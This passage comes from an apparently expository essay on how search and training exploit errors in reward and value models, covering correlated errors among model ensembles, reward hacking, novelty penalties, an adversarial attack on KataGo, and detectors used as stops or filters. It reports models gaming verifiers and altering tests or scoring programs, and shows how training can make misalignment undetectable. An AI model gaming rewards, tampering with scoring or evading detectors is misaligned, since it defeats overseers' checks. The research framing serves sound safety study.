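Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but can underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose people slightly preferred longer summaries in the training data, and five models learned to award 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per extra sentence. As a summary gets longer, the models disagree more, but their mean score rises faster than their disagreement. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean still leaves about 0.86 points per extra sentence, and taking the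 lowest score leaves 0.8, so either rule would favour ever longer summaries.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar collapse even with several models as evaluators. It trained a model on maths problems, using the evaluators' judgments of its solutions as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the combined reward kept rising. The combined reward was smoother than the reward from a single evaluator, but accuracy declined late in training in both cases.

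### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

If shared pretraining is the problem, combining models from different companies might help, but the evidence so far suggests that it helps less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. On the first set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

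Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and size. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Replacing weak value models with better ones could therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

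*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this effect in a panel of nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent.

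Disagreement was still informative on these ordinary items. The majority was wrong 37% of the time when any model dissented and 9% of the time when all nine agreed. If the models' errors had been independent, the error rate when all nine agreed would have been about 0.02%. A planner that searches for a high unanimous score would also be searching among the cases where all nine models are wrong.

Some of the items were ambiguous, which could make the models look more alike than they are. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation of their errors to 0.46. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of independent models to 1.9, and the three pairs with the most similar errors were all made up of models from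 different companies. Excluding one method with unstable results, more complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were in Kohli's panel, but the trend Kim and colleagues found gives no reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

Shared errors can also be confident. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small exploratory test on 46 difficult science questions. All four models compared, from OpenAI and Anthropic, got six of them wrong. When models from both companies gave the same wrong answer, each model tended to give it consistently.

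Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing families brings so little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving that rate for each model, at a correlation of 0.36, reduces the share to 4.2%. So a more accurate second model can be better than a more different one.

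Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

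They also found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that models share some errors. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. This is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof because the method adds a fact that isn't in the scores. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false. Contradictions alone could prove a minimum of 2% to 11% false.

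The other shared errors produce no contradiction, because both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Such errors look exactly like correct answers, and models trained to be consistent make proportionally more of them. Value models that read captions would pass this kind of test on the captioned faces. Shown a frown captioned "happy", they would all accept the claim that the person was happy and reject the claim that the person was sad.

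## How have novelty signals fared in trained systems?

Designers rarely know the things that determine how much search a detector can withstand, such as how common misfires are. Experiments with language models give more direct evidence. When developers optimize answers more and more strongly against a reward model, the answers' true quality usually rises at first and later falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward model overoptimization, or reward hacking. A good novelty signal would prevent the later decline in quality while preserving the early gain.

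Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people rate answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true value and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. For best-of-N, the gain in the gold score closely followed the curve

d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

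and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at 100 candidates, for example, the formula would put it back at its starting level at about five million.

More training data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for a simple case in which true values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons mentions at most 2M answers, and it gives no reason to prefer any of the others. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given question, even a perfect choice gains on average at most

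σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

A KL divergence of K separately limits the gain to σ√(2K), so letting K grow much beyond log(pM) has little benefit. When p is 1%, the limit is 3.6σ for 30,000 comparisons and 4.2σ for 300,000. Ten times as much data therefore justifies comparing roughly ten times as many candidates, but the extra gain is modest.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of up to about 8 nats. As the number of training comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose in line with √(log M). For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about equally well.

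Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state as a theorem that as best-of-N selection gets stronger, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once. The theorem as stated covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is good if its score puts it in the top tenth, except that answers between the top thousandth and the top hundred-thousandth are bad. Best-of-100 then picks a good answer about 90% of the time, best-of-10,000 about 10% of the time and best-of-10-million almost always. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if average quality has a single peak as the score rises, and a developer who saw quality start to fall would then know that the best N had passed.

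Khalaf and colleagues used very small reward models and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. As selection grew stronger, quality often rose and then fell. With some reward models it fell from the start, so the best policy was not to select at all.

### Overoptimization during training

Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the language model, so the trained model can produce answers that the original would almost never have given. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing stories. The reward model's score rose throughout, but scores on an outside benchmark for each task peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to a final 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to a final 54.8 for stories.

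A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily help. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, then used the judges to train story writers. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before answering, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from a separate gold model. Between their peak and the end of training, writers lost an average of 60 rating points with a verdict-only judge and 130 with a reasoning judge.

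In one case, training a reasoning judge raised its accuracy on a fixed set of stories from about 60% to 83%. A writer trained with the improved judge peaked at a rating of 803 but then fell to 501, while a writer trained with the original judge finished at 542.

The gold model was a verdict-only judge from the same family, so it may have favoured writers trained by similar judges. When another large model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the verdict-only side 42 times, which is no clear preference. Still, the result suggests that a breakdown detector's accuracy on a fixed collection of cases may be a poor guide to how well it will work once a model has trained against it.

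### Penalizing what a second network cannot predict

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for a novelty signal. Some reinforcement learning systems get a bonus for reaching situations whose features they cannot yet predict, which encourages them to explore. Yu and colleagues turned this bonus into a penalty. Their method has four steps.

1. Have the language model answer a set of ordinary questions.
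2. Run each answer x through the reward model and record T(x), the activations at an intermediate layer.
3. Train a second, smaller network to predict these activations from the same text. Call its prediction P(x).
4. When choosing among new answers, subtract a multiple of the squared error ‖P(x) − T(x)‖² from the reward model's score.

As with other prediction-error detectors, a large error should mark an unfamiliar answer. The second network needs no human labels.

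Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and counted how often the selected answer was correct. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder problems of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell of the table gives the best accuracy reached with any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512.

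| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Novelty signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the fall in accuracy, leaving it almost 10 points higher at 512 candidates than with the reward model alone. The advantage was smaller when each method used its best number of candidates, with 82.6% accuracy with the penalty and 79.3% without it. On BigBench-Hard, stopping early with the reward model alone gave 17.3%, compared with 11.0% from searching all 512 candidates with the penalty.

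The novelty signal did best alone on the two harder tests, where the reward model was a poor guide. Even on GSM8K, it needed most of the weight to improve accuracy much. Yu and colleagues put both signals on the same scale and varied the novelty signal's share of the combined score. With 512 candidates, accuracy was 72.5% at a 20% share, barely better than without the novelty signal, and 81.0% at an 80% share.

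### What the signal detected

The novelty signal partly detected the format of the answer. The model was instructed to finish with its answer after a row of hash signs. In one example from the paper, a long, wrong solution that lacked this ending ranked first of 1,000 answers under the reward model, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On a different question, the penalty moved a short, correct solution with the required ending from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues say that most answers to easier problems contain the right number but some break the format, and that the novelty signal filters those out.

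The paper did not measure how much of the improvement came from catching answers that the marking program couldn't read. The BigBench-Hard results suggest that it could be a lot. Many of those questions have only a few possible answers, so even random guessing should score above 1.7%. A likely explanation is that the reward model favoured long answers that the program couldn't read. Catching these answers is useful, but a simple check of the last line might work just as well. Catching them is also much easier than noticing that a well-formatted answer rests on a misunderstood value.

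Accuracy also depended on what the second network had to predict. When it predicted the activations of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. The reward model's activations evidently carry information about which answers are unusual in ways that matter for the task.

Predicting the reward model's activations more accurately made the detector slightly worse. Four lightweight versions of the second network had training errors between 0.24 and 0.28, and accuracy at 512 candidates between 81.3% and 82.2%. Two versions with the reward model's full architecture cut the training error to 0.127, but their accuracy was 78.4% and 80.2%. This is probably because a capable network learns how the reward model computes its activations, and can then predict them for strange answers as well. If it became an exact copy of the reward model's early layers,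 its error would be zero on every input and it would detect nothing. The method therefore relies on the second network failing to generalize to strange answers, and its error on ordinary answers doesn't show whether it will.

In the example of the captioned faces, suppose the reward model's activations reflect only the caption. A second network that learned to predict them from the caption will also predict them correctly for a frown captioned "happy", so the picture will seem familiar. If the second network had happened to learn from the face instead, it would predict the activations for "sad" and make a large error. Either version of the second network would fit the training pictures perfectly. The detector works here only if the second network uses a different feature than the reward model does, and nothing in its training encourages that.

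Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting. Answers are normally distributed vectors, and the true reward and the reward model are both linear functions of them that can differ only in directions the training data don't cover. Novelty therefore measures exactly the part of an answer that can mislead the reward model. With the penalty, the shortfall from the best candidate stays bounded as N grows, whereas without it the shortfall grows in proportion to √(log N). But the setting assumes that the reward model makes no errors on familiar answers. Ordinary best-of-N also keeps improving in this setting, rather than rising and then falling. It always achieves the same fraction of the best possible gain, about 71% if the misleading part of the score varies as much as the true reward.

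The search was also modest. Best-of-512 has a KL divergence of about 5.2 nats, and the language model produced its candidates without regard to the novelty signal. Selection favoured answers with a low prediction error, but it could exploit a flaw in the signal only if one of the 512 answers happened to trigger it. Training a model to raise the penalized score would be a much harder test, because the model could learn to produce such answers often.

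### Training against a novelty penalty

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained language models against a score with a novelty penalty. Their reward model compresses each answer into a small set of internal features, and they trained it to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. They compared the features of answers from before and after reinforcement learning. Answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers, far from the original model's answers in Mahalanobis distance, while normal answers stayed close. The pattern held across four language models and 15 datasets.

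Miao and colleagues use distance from the original model's features for both a penalty and a monitor. The penalty lowers the reward of answers whose features lie far from the original model's. The model can still change its wording, which the usual KL penalty discourages, as long as the features stay close to the original ones. The monitor tracks the share of answers flagged as outliers. If the original features are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that an answer from the original model would lie at least that far out. Miao and colleagues flag an answer if this probability is below 1%. About 1% of the original model's answers should then be flagged, and a much larger share during training is a reason to stop.

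They report that the new reward model improved the trained chatbots, as judged by GPT-4, and that adding the penalty improved them further. This is better evidence than a best-of-N test, because the optimization could act on the penalty directly. But GPT-4 both identified the hacked answers and judged the results, so neither step would reveal an error that GPT-4 also makes. A low share of outliers is also weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong once a model has been trained to keep its features close to the original ones, because the training would produce a low share either way.

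Compressing the features also makes the detector more likely to miss what the reward model misses. Discarding irrelevant detail removes some false cues, such as the length of an answer, but what counts as irrelevant depends on the preference labels. On the captioned faces, the discarded detail could include the face.

In some reward hacking, no single answer is unusual. In experiments by Baldo and colleagues, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% by the end of training, and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One reply that begins with "Okay" is ordinary, so a detector that examines replies one at a time has no basis for flagging it. The repetition is visible only when many replies are compared.

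Baldo and colleagues addressed this by having a language model read 32 recent answers every five training steps, look for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and write a penalty for each one. A second model then checked every answer against the current list. With these penalties, the counselling model's score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, and the story model's score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. Each final score was higher than that model's peak when trained on the reward model alone.

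These are written rules rather than a familiarity score, and they work only for habits that the first model notices and can describe. The share of replies starting with "Okay" kept growing at the same rate until the list included a penalty for it. The small declines at the end may mean that some habits went unnoticed.

### When familiar answers went with more hacking

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a model is less safe when its answers stay close to the training data, the opposite of the assumption behind novelty penalties. They first trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They made three versions, with β, the setting that controls how tightly this training holds the model to its starting point, at 0.31, 1 and 2.38. They then trained each version further against the average score of three small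 reward models while tracking its accuracy on GSM8K.

Measured reward hacking increased as the hold tightened, with damage scores of 31, 43 and 146. The most tightly held version also gave answers closest to the reward models' training data, at a distance of about 0.163 in one reward model's features, compared with 0.175 for the loosest version. A familiarity score would therefore have rated the most damaged version as the safest. Disagreement among the three reward models, however, rose with the damage, from 1.80 to 2.09.

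The evidence for this is weak. It comes from a workshop paper with three conditions and no reported repeats. Sahoo and colleagues describe the perfect ordering of the three damage scores as statistically significant, but three numbers fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The setting β also controlled a penalty in the second stage of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage.

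The damage score has a more serious problem. It divides the reward models' score and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy from the score, and adds up only the positive differences. A negative difference should mean that accuracy has improved more than the score, but the paper takes it to mean that the reward models overestimate performance, which contradicts the paper's own definition.

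The gap was negative for most of the training, and in the loosest version it reached about minus three million. The likely cause is a starting accuracy of zero. The formula adds a constant of about 0.00000012 to prevent division by zero, and an accuracy of 36% divided by that constant is three million. Any correct answers later in training would make the gap hugely negative, and the damage score would count that gap as zero. The loosest version's low damage score could be partly or wholly an artefact of this calculation.

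The proposed explanation doesn't fit the measurements either. According to Sahoo and colleagues, a tight hold makes a model's answers less varied, which pushes them outside the reward models' training data. But the three versions' answers were almost equally varied before the second stage, and the tightly held answers were closer to the training data. The proof in the appendix also shows variety increasing with β, but the explanation requires it to decrease.

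The study therefore doesn't establish that familiarity makes hacking worse. Closeness to the training data and safety are different quantities, and an experiment has to measure both. Staying close can also limit performance. When Raychev and colleagues varied how tightly training held a story-writing model to its original version, the tightest setting reached a peak gold rating of 357 at a KL divergence of about 0.06 nats. The loosest reached 1,122 at about 0.89 nats, so at such small distances the constraint was mostly preventing improvement.

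### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

The language models above choose or learn to write single answers, but some systems plan many moves ahead. One is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its value network looks at a board position and estimates who is winning. KataGo searches through possible moves and chooses ones that lead to positions the network rates highly.

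In 2022, Tony Wang and co-authors described an attack on the Go program KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it learned to win reliably despite being a poor Go player by normal standards. Its best-known method gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo's network treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. A human player can see the danger, and people learned to win this way without a computer's help. Letting KataGo look further ahead made the attack less effective but did not stop it.

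The attacker searched for the mistake, so the case doesn't show that a planner would find it alone. But KataGo's own search contributed by choosing the moves that led to the ring, because its network rated the resulting positions as winning. This is how a planner ends up in a misfire, and it happened to KataGo despite its having learned from an enormous number of games against itself.

In the 2024 paper *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tom Tseng and co-authors tried to repair the weakness. They trained KataGo on positions that contained such rings, put it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and tried a network with a different architecture. Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

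None of the three repairs was a novelty detector. A detector might have helped, since large rings are rare in ordinary games. But rarity alone is a poor warning in Go, where almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. A useful detector would have to recognize that the ring is unusual in a way that affects who wins. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring, so the network had not learned the general rule even from many examples of the mistake.

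## Does a check survive if the planner is not selected on it?

Developers can use the same breakdown detector as a penalty, a filter, or a stop. A penalty lowers the score of any plan that looks unfamiliar. A filter removes flagged plans, and the planner carries out the best of the rest. A stop tests only the plan the planner has already chosen, and a flag ends the run so that people can investigate. Only the stop is an unscored check, meaning a test whose result is not used to find or choose the plan.

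In the million-plan example, about 100 plans are misfires, and the detector misses 1% of misfires. The best misfire scores about 8.5 and the best ordinary plan about 4.9, so the winner is almost certainly a misfire. A stop flags it 99% of the time, so about 1% of runs carry out a misfire, compared with 58% for a filter.

| Plans compared | Filter: carries out a misfire | Stop: carries out a misfire | Stop: halts | Stop: carries out an ordinary plan |
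|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 2% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.6% | 62% | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | 58% | 1% | 99% | almost never |
| 100,000,000 | almost 100% | 1% | 99% | almost never |

With a stop, the chance of carrying out a misfire is the chance that the winner is a misfire, multiplied by the miss rate. It can't exceed the miss rate, however many plans the planner compares. A filter can let the chance rise above the miss rate, because it could miss any of the misfires in the pool.

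The drawback is that nearly every run halts. When the planner chooses from a million plans, even a winning plan that passes the detector is almost certainly a misfire. The developers learn only that the planner's value model is broken.

If misfires are rare, the filter seems the better choice at 10,000 plans. It carries out an ordinary plan 99% of the time, while the stop halts most runs and barely lowers the risk. But if one plan in 100 were a misfire, the filter's risk would be about 62%, and the stop's would still be 1%. Developers who don't know how common misfires are have a good reason to prefer the stop.

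### What the 1% assumes

The calculation assumes that the detector is no more likely to miss a high-scoring misfire than a low-scoring one. Suppose instead that the 1% of misfires it misses score 8 on average, while the rest still score 6. The overall miss rate is still 1%, but the winning plan is now an undetected misfire about 27% of the time with a million plans and about 90% of the time with 100 million. This could happen if the detector uses the value model's own features, because a plan that exploits an error in those features may score very high and look familiar.

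So the miss rate that matters is the share of winning misfires that the detector fails to flag. Developers can measure it if they have another way to judge a plan, such as a careful investigation. If they investigate 300 winning misfires and find that the detector flagged every one, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of winning misfires. They can collect those cases quickly if the planner finds a misfire in nearly every run.

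The 1% applies only to a single run. If the developers respond to a flag by running the same planner again on a million new plans, the chance that they have carried out a misfire reaches about 10% after ten runs and 50% after 69. If they keep going until a plan passes, they will almost certainly carry out a misfire.

Repairing the value model is more sensible, but it can also make the planner more likely to carry out an undetected misfire. Suppose the developers correct U using the flagged plans, and this removes 99% of the misfires that the detector can see. About two misfires per million plans remain, and the detector misses one of them. The planner now carries out an undetected misfire in about 41% of runs. Misfires are far rarer than before, but the visible ones had been halting most runs. Removing all the visible misfires would raise the risk to 58%, the same as with the filter, because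 the repair and the filter would then remove exactly the same plans.

Developers should still repair known errors. But after a repair guided by flags, the old miss rate no longer applies, and they need a new check or a more general repair that also removes the kinds of misfires the detector can't pick up.

### Training against a check or holding it back

The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes a similar distinction for training whole AI systems. In its example, 10% of the available training ideas produce an aligned AI, meaning one with the goals its designers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned AI is enough to make it pass.

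If the developers add the test to the training objective, an AI that passes probably still has only a 10% chance of being aligned, because training will turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. The post presents this as likely, not proven. If they save the test for the end, discard any AI that fails and try another idea at random, Bayes' rule gives an AI that passes a 50% chance of being aligned, because 9% of all the AIs they train are aligned and pass, and another 9% are misaligned and pass.

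A commenter pointed out that the ideas probably don't succeed or fail independently. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. Developers who keep trying until an AI passes will then always get one eventually, and it will be aligned 10% of the time, the same as if they had never tested it. If they give up after the first failure, an AI that passes is aligned 50% of the time. A series of failures is evidence that none of the ideas work, and developers who keep trying ignore that evidence.

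The 50% also depends on choosing the next idea at random. A planner that works down its list of plans from the top does not choose at random, which is why the filter does so badly in the table. According to the post, real developers use earlier test results to decide what to try next and can overfit to a test this way, but in practice this is much less of a problem than overfitting to the training objective.

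Holding a check back also means giving up any improvement from selecting on it. For example, the penalty that Yu and colleagues added to a reward model improved the selected answers. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when held back, and that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure afterwards.

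Developers can also train against one evaluator and keep others for testing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against one verifier and then judged them with a panel of three models from different families. Such a panel can expose errors specific to the training verifier, but not errors that the panel shares with it.

### How a check wears out

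Even a check that never enters the score can affect later plans if people act on its results. Statisticians have an exact treatment of a closely related problem, how often an analyst can reuse a holdout set (data kept out of training and used to test the result). If the analyst uses one test result to decide what to try next, the later attempts are no longer independent of the holdout set.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how misleading a holdout score can be when the holdout set was also used to choose a classifier's attributes. The experiment used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a coin flip as its label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction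 in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%.

The analyst required each correlation to exceed one standard deviation, and about 500 of the 10,000 attributes do so in both sets by chance. Their correlations with the holdout labels average only about 0.015, but together they shift the classifier's total towards the right label by about a third of a standard deviation. That is enough for the classifier to be right 63% of the time on those particular cases.

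Dwork and colleagues' remedy is Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. It works as follows for each quantity the analyst wants to check.

1. Compute the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, report the training average. The analyst learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
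3. Otherwise, report the holdout average with some random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The noise keeps any single holdout case from having much effect on the answers. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted results stays below roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes the same limit and proposes a different holdout method for confirming hypotheses formed on other data. A planner under strong optimization would reach the limit sooner than an ordinary analyst, because nearly every run could add an overfitted result.

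For checks that return only yes or no, Dwork and colleagues use a counting argument. Suppose a check has at most a β chance of error on anything chosen in advance. If the answers so far could have come out in ℓ different ways, they could have led to at most ℓ different choices, so the chance of an error on the final choice is at most ℓβ. A thousand answers with no more than three failures can come out in about 170 million ways, and a big enough holdout set can make β far smaller than one in 170 million. Without a limit on failures, the number of ways would have about 300 digits.

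A breakdown detector with a 1% miss rate starts with a much higher chance of error. Suppose every plan fixed in advance has a 1% chance of falling in a blind spot. If developers see seven yes-or-no answers about other plans before choosing one, there are 128 possible sequences of answers. Counting 1% for each sequence gives a bound of 128%, which guarantees nothing. A single familiarity score reported to three decimal places could have the same effect. Halting at every flag and accepting the first plan that passes reveals less information, because developers can reach the tenth attempt only after nine flags. The risk is then at most 1% per attempt.

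These are worst-case bounds, and developers who don't try to exploit the detector may do much better. The bounds also cover only what people learn from the answers. A value model that reads captions would pass a holdout set of faces with matching captions on the first use, before anyone had learned anything from the answers.

### Checks that bring in outside information

Since the scores of several value models can't reveal an error that all of them share, a useful check has to add information from another source. The best case is an exact verifier, such as a program that accepts only valid formal proofs. Developers don't have to hold such a verifier back, so they can use it to filter any number of candidates or even train against it.

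But a verifier is exact only about the property it tests. A valid proof can establish something other than what its readers wanted, and software tests cover only some of the behaviour that people care about. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that training against verifiable rewards can also lead to reward hacking.

The planner also must not be able to tamper with the verifier. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that an evaluation's scoring has to measure what the evaluator intends and resist subversion by the model. This is especially difficult if the model can run code. NIST cites researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who saw models try, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring program.

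Observed outcomes can also provide a check. An engineer who uses a learned model to design a protein can make the protein and measure it. The measurement doesn't depend on the model's predictions, so it can expose an error that every available model shares. A planner's equivalent is a small, reversible trial, which works if the outcome becomes visible before serious harm occurs and the plan doesn't interfere with the measurement. In the captioned-faces example, a photograph of the result would be a poor measurement because the AI can edit the caption, so somebody would have to look at the person directly.

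Human answers can settle what the designers meant, which no measurement can. One question is enough to decide between smiles and captions. Ten such questions could pick out one concept from 1,024, if someone has identified the ten pairs of features and found, for each pair, a situation where the two features conflict.

Armstrong's siren worlds show the danger of searching for plans that win human approval. Pausing for a person to review the plan reduces this danger, because the person sees only the winning plan, which the planner didn't select for its effect on them. Some danger remains, because a plan that misleads a value model trained on human judgments may mislead a human for the same reason.

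### Changes that should not matter

Another kind of check is to alter a plan in a way that shouldn't affect its true value and see whether the score changes. If a value model gives a smiling face a high score with the caption "happy" and a low score without it, the model is relying on the caption. The reverse test keeps the caption and replaces the smile with a frown, which should lower the score. Akter and co-authors (*Findings of the ACL*, 2026) apply this idea in stress tests of evaluators to separate improvements in content from gains from superficial features such as formatting.

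A variant of the earlier best-of-512 example shows what such a test can measure. Suppose true values and errors each have a variance of 1, and half of the error variance comes from a plan's wording and half from misjudging its content. The winning plan scores about 4.3 on average, of which 2.15 is true value and 1.07 comes from each kind of error. If the developers have the plan reworded and score it again, the average score falls to about 3.2 because the lucky wording is gone. The 1.07 from misjudged content remains, because the value model misjudges the content however it is worded.

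The test needs no labels, but someone has to know which changes are irrelevant, and that is part of what the value model was supposed to learn. A person who has never thought about captions won't think to remove them. Some alterations also change more than intended. Shortening an answer may remove padding or a necessary warning, so people have to confirm that the altered version is equivalent.

Repeated use weakens stress tests as it does other checks. If developers discard every plan that fails a rewording test and keep searching, they will end up with plans whose scores survive rewording. Some of those plans will be good, and the others will exploit errors that rewording doesn't affect.

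### Guarantees for selected inputs

A few methods have guarantees that hold even when a search chose the input. Certified robustness proves that changing an input by less than a certain distance won't change a model's answer. Since the proof covers every input within that distance, even a very strong search can't find an exception there.

Randomized smoothing is one way to get such a certificate. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies get the same answer, no change to the input smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the majority. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, that limit is about 1.16. Developers could apply the same method to a detector.

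However, the certificate is local, and it shows that a verdict is stable, not that it is correct. If the detector confidently treats a misfire as familiar, smoothing will certify the mistake. Detectors with proven guarantees for catching altered images have also been weak so far, as Tramèr's comparison showed.

Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee. In its ordinary form, developers measure the model's prediction error on cases with known true values, find the error that 90% of those cases stay below, and use it as a margin around new predictions. The resulting interval will contain the true value at least 90% of the time if the new case comes from the same source as the old ones. A plan selected by search comes from a different source, so the guarantee does not cover it.

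*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the guarantee to inputs that the model helped to choose. The method weights each known case by how much more likely the search is to pick it than the original source was to produce it. This requires knowing both probabilities, and the search must never pick anything that the original source could not have produced.

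Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins that vary at 13 sites. Researchers had already measured all 8,192 variants, so the true brightness of every design was known. The team trained a model on 96 to 384 variants, then chose designs with a weaker or stronger preference for high predicted brightness. The intervals contained the true value at least about 90% of the time, as the method guarantees, but they widened as selection became stronger. With strong selection and little training data, many intervals covered the entire range of brightness, so they contained the true value but gave no useful information about it.

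A larger test used a neural network and more than eight million variants of a virus shell protein. At the strongest selection, over 17% of the designs received infinitely wide intervals. An infinite interval is an accurate warning that the data can't support any limit on the error.

For 90% coverage, the interval is infinite if the chosen plan's weight is more than 10% of the total. Labelled cases, whose true values are known, have an average weight of about 1, so their number must be at least about nine times the chosen plan's weight to keep the interval finite. A typical winner under best-of-512 has a weight of about 190, so its interval needs about 1,700 labelled cases. With a million candidates, the weight is about 370,000 and the requirement is about 3.3 million cases. A finite interval for the winner thus takes about three times as many labelled cases as the planner has candidates.

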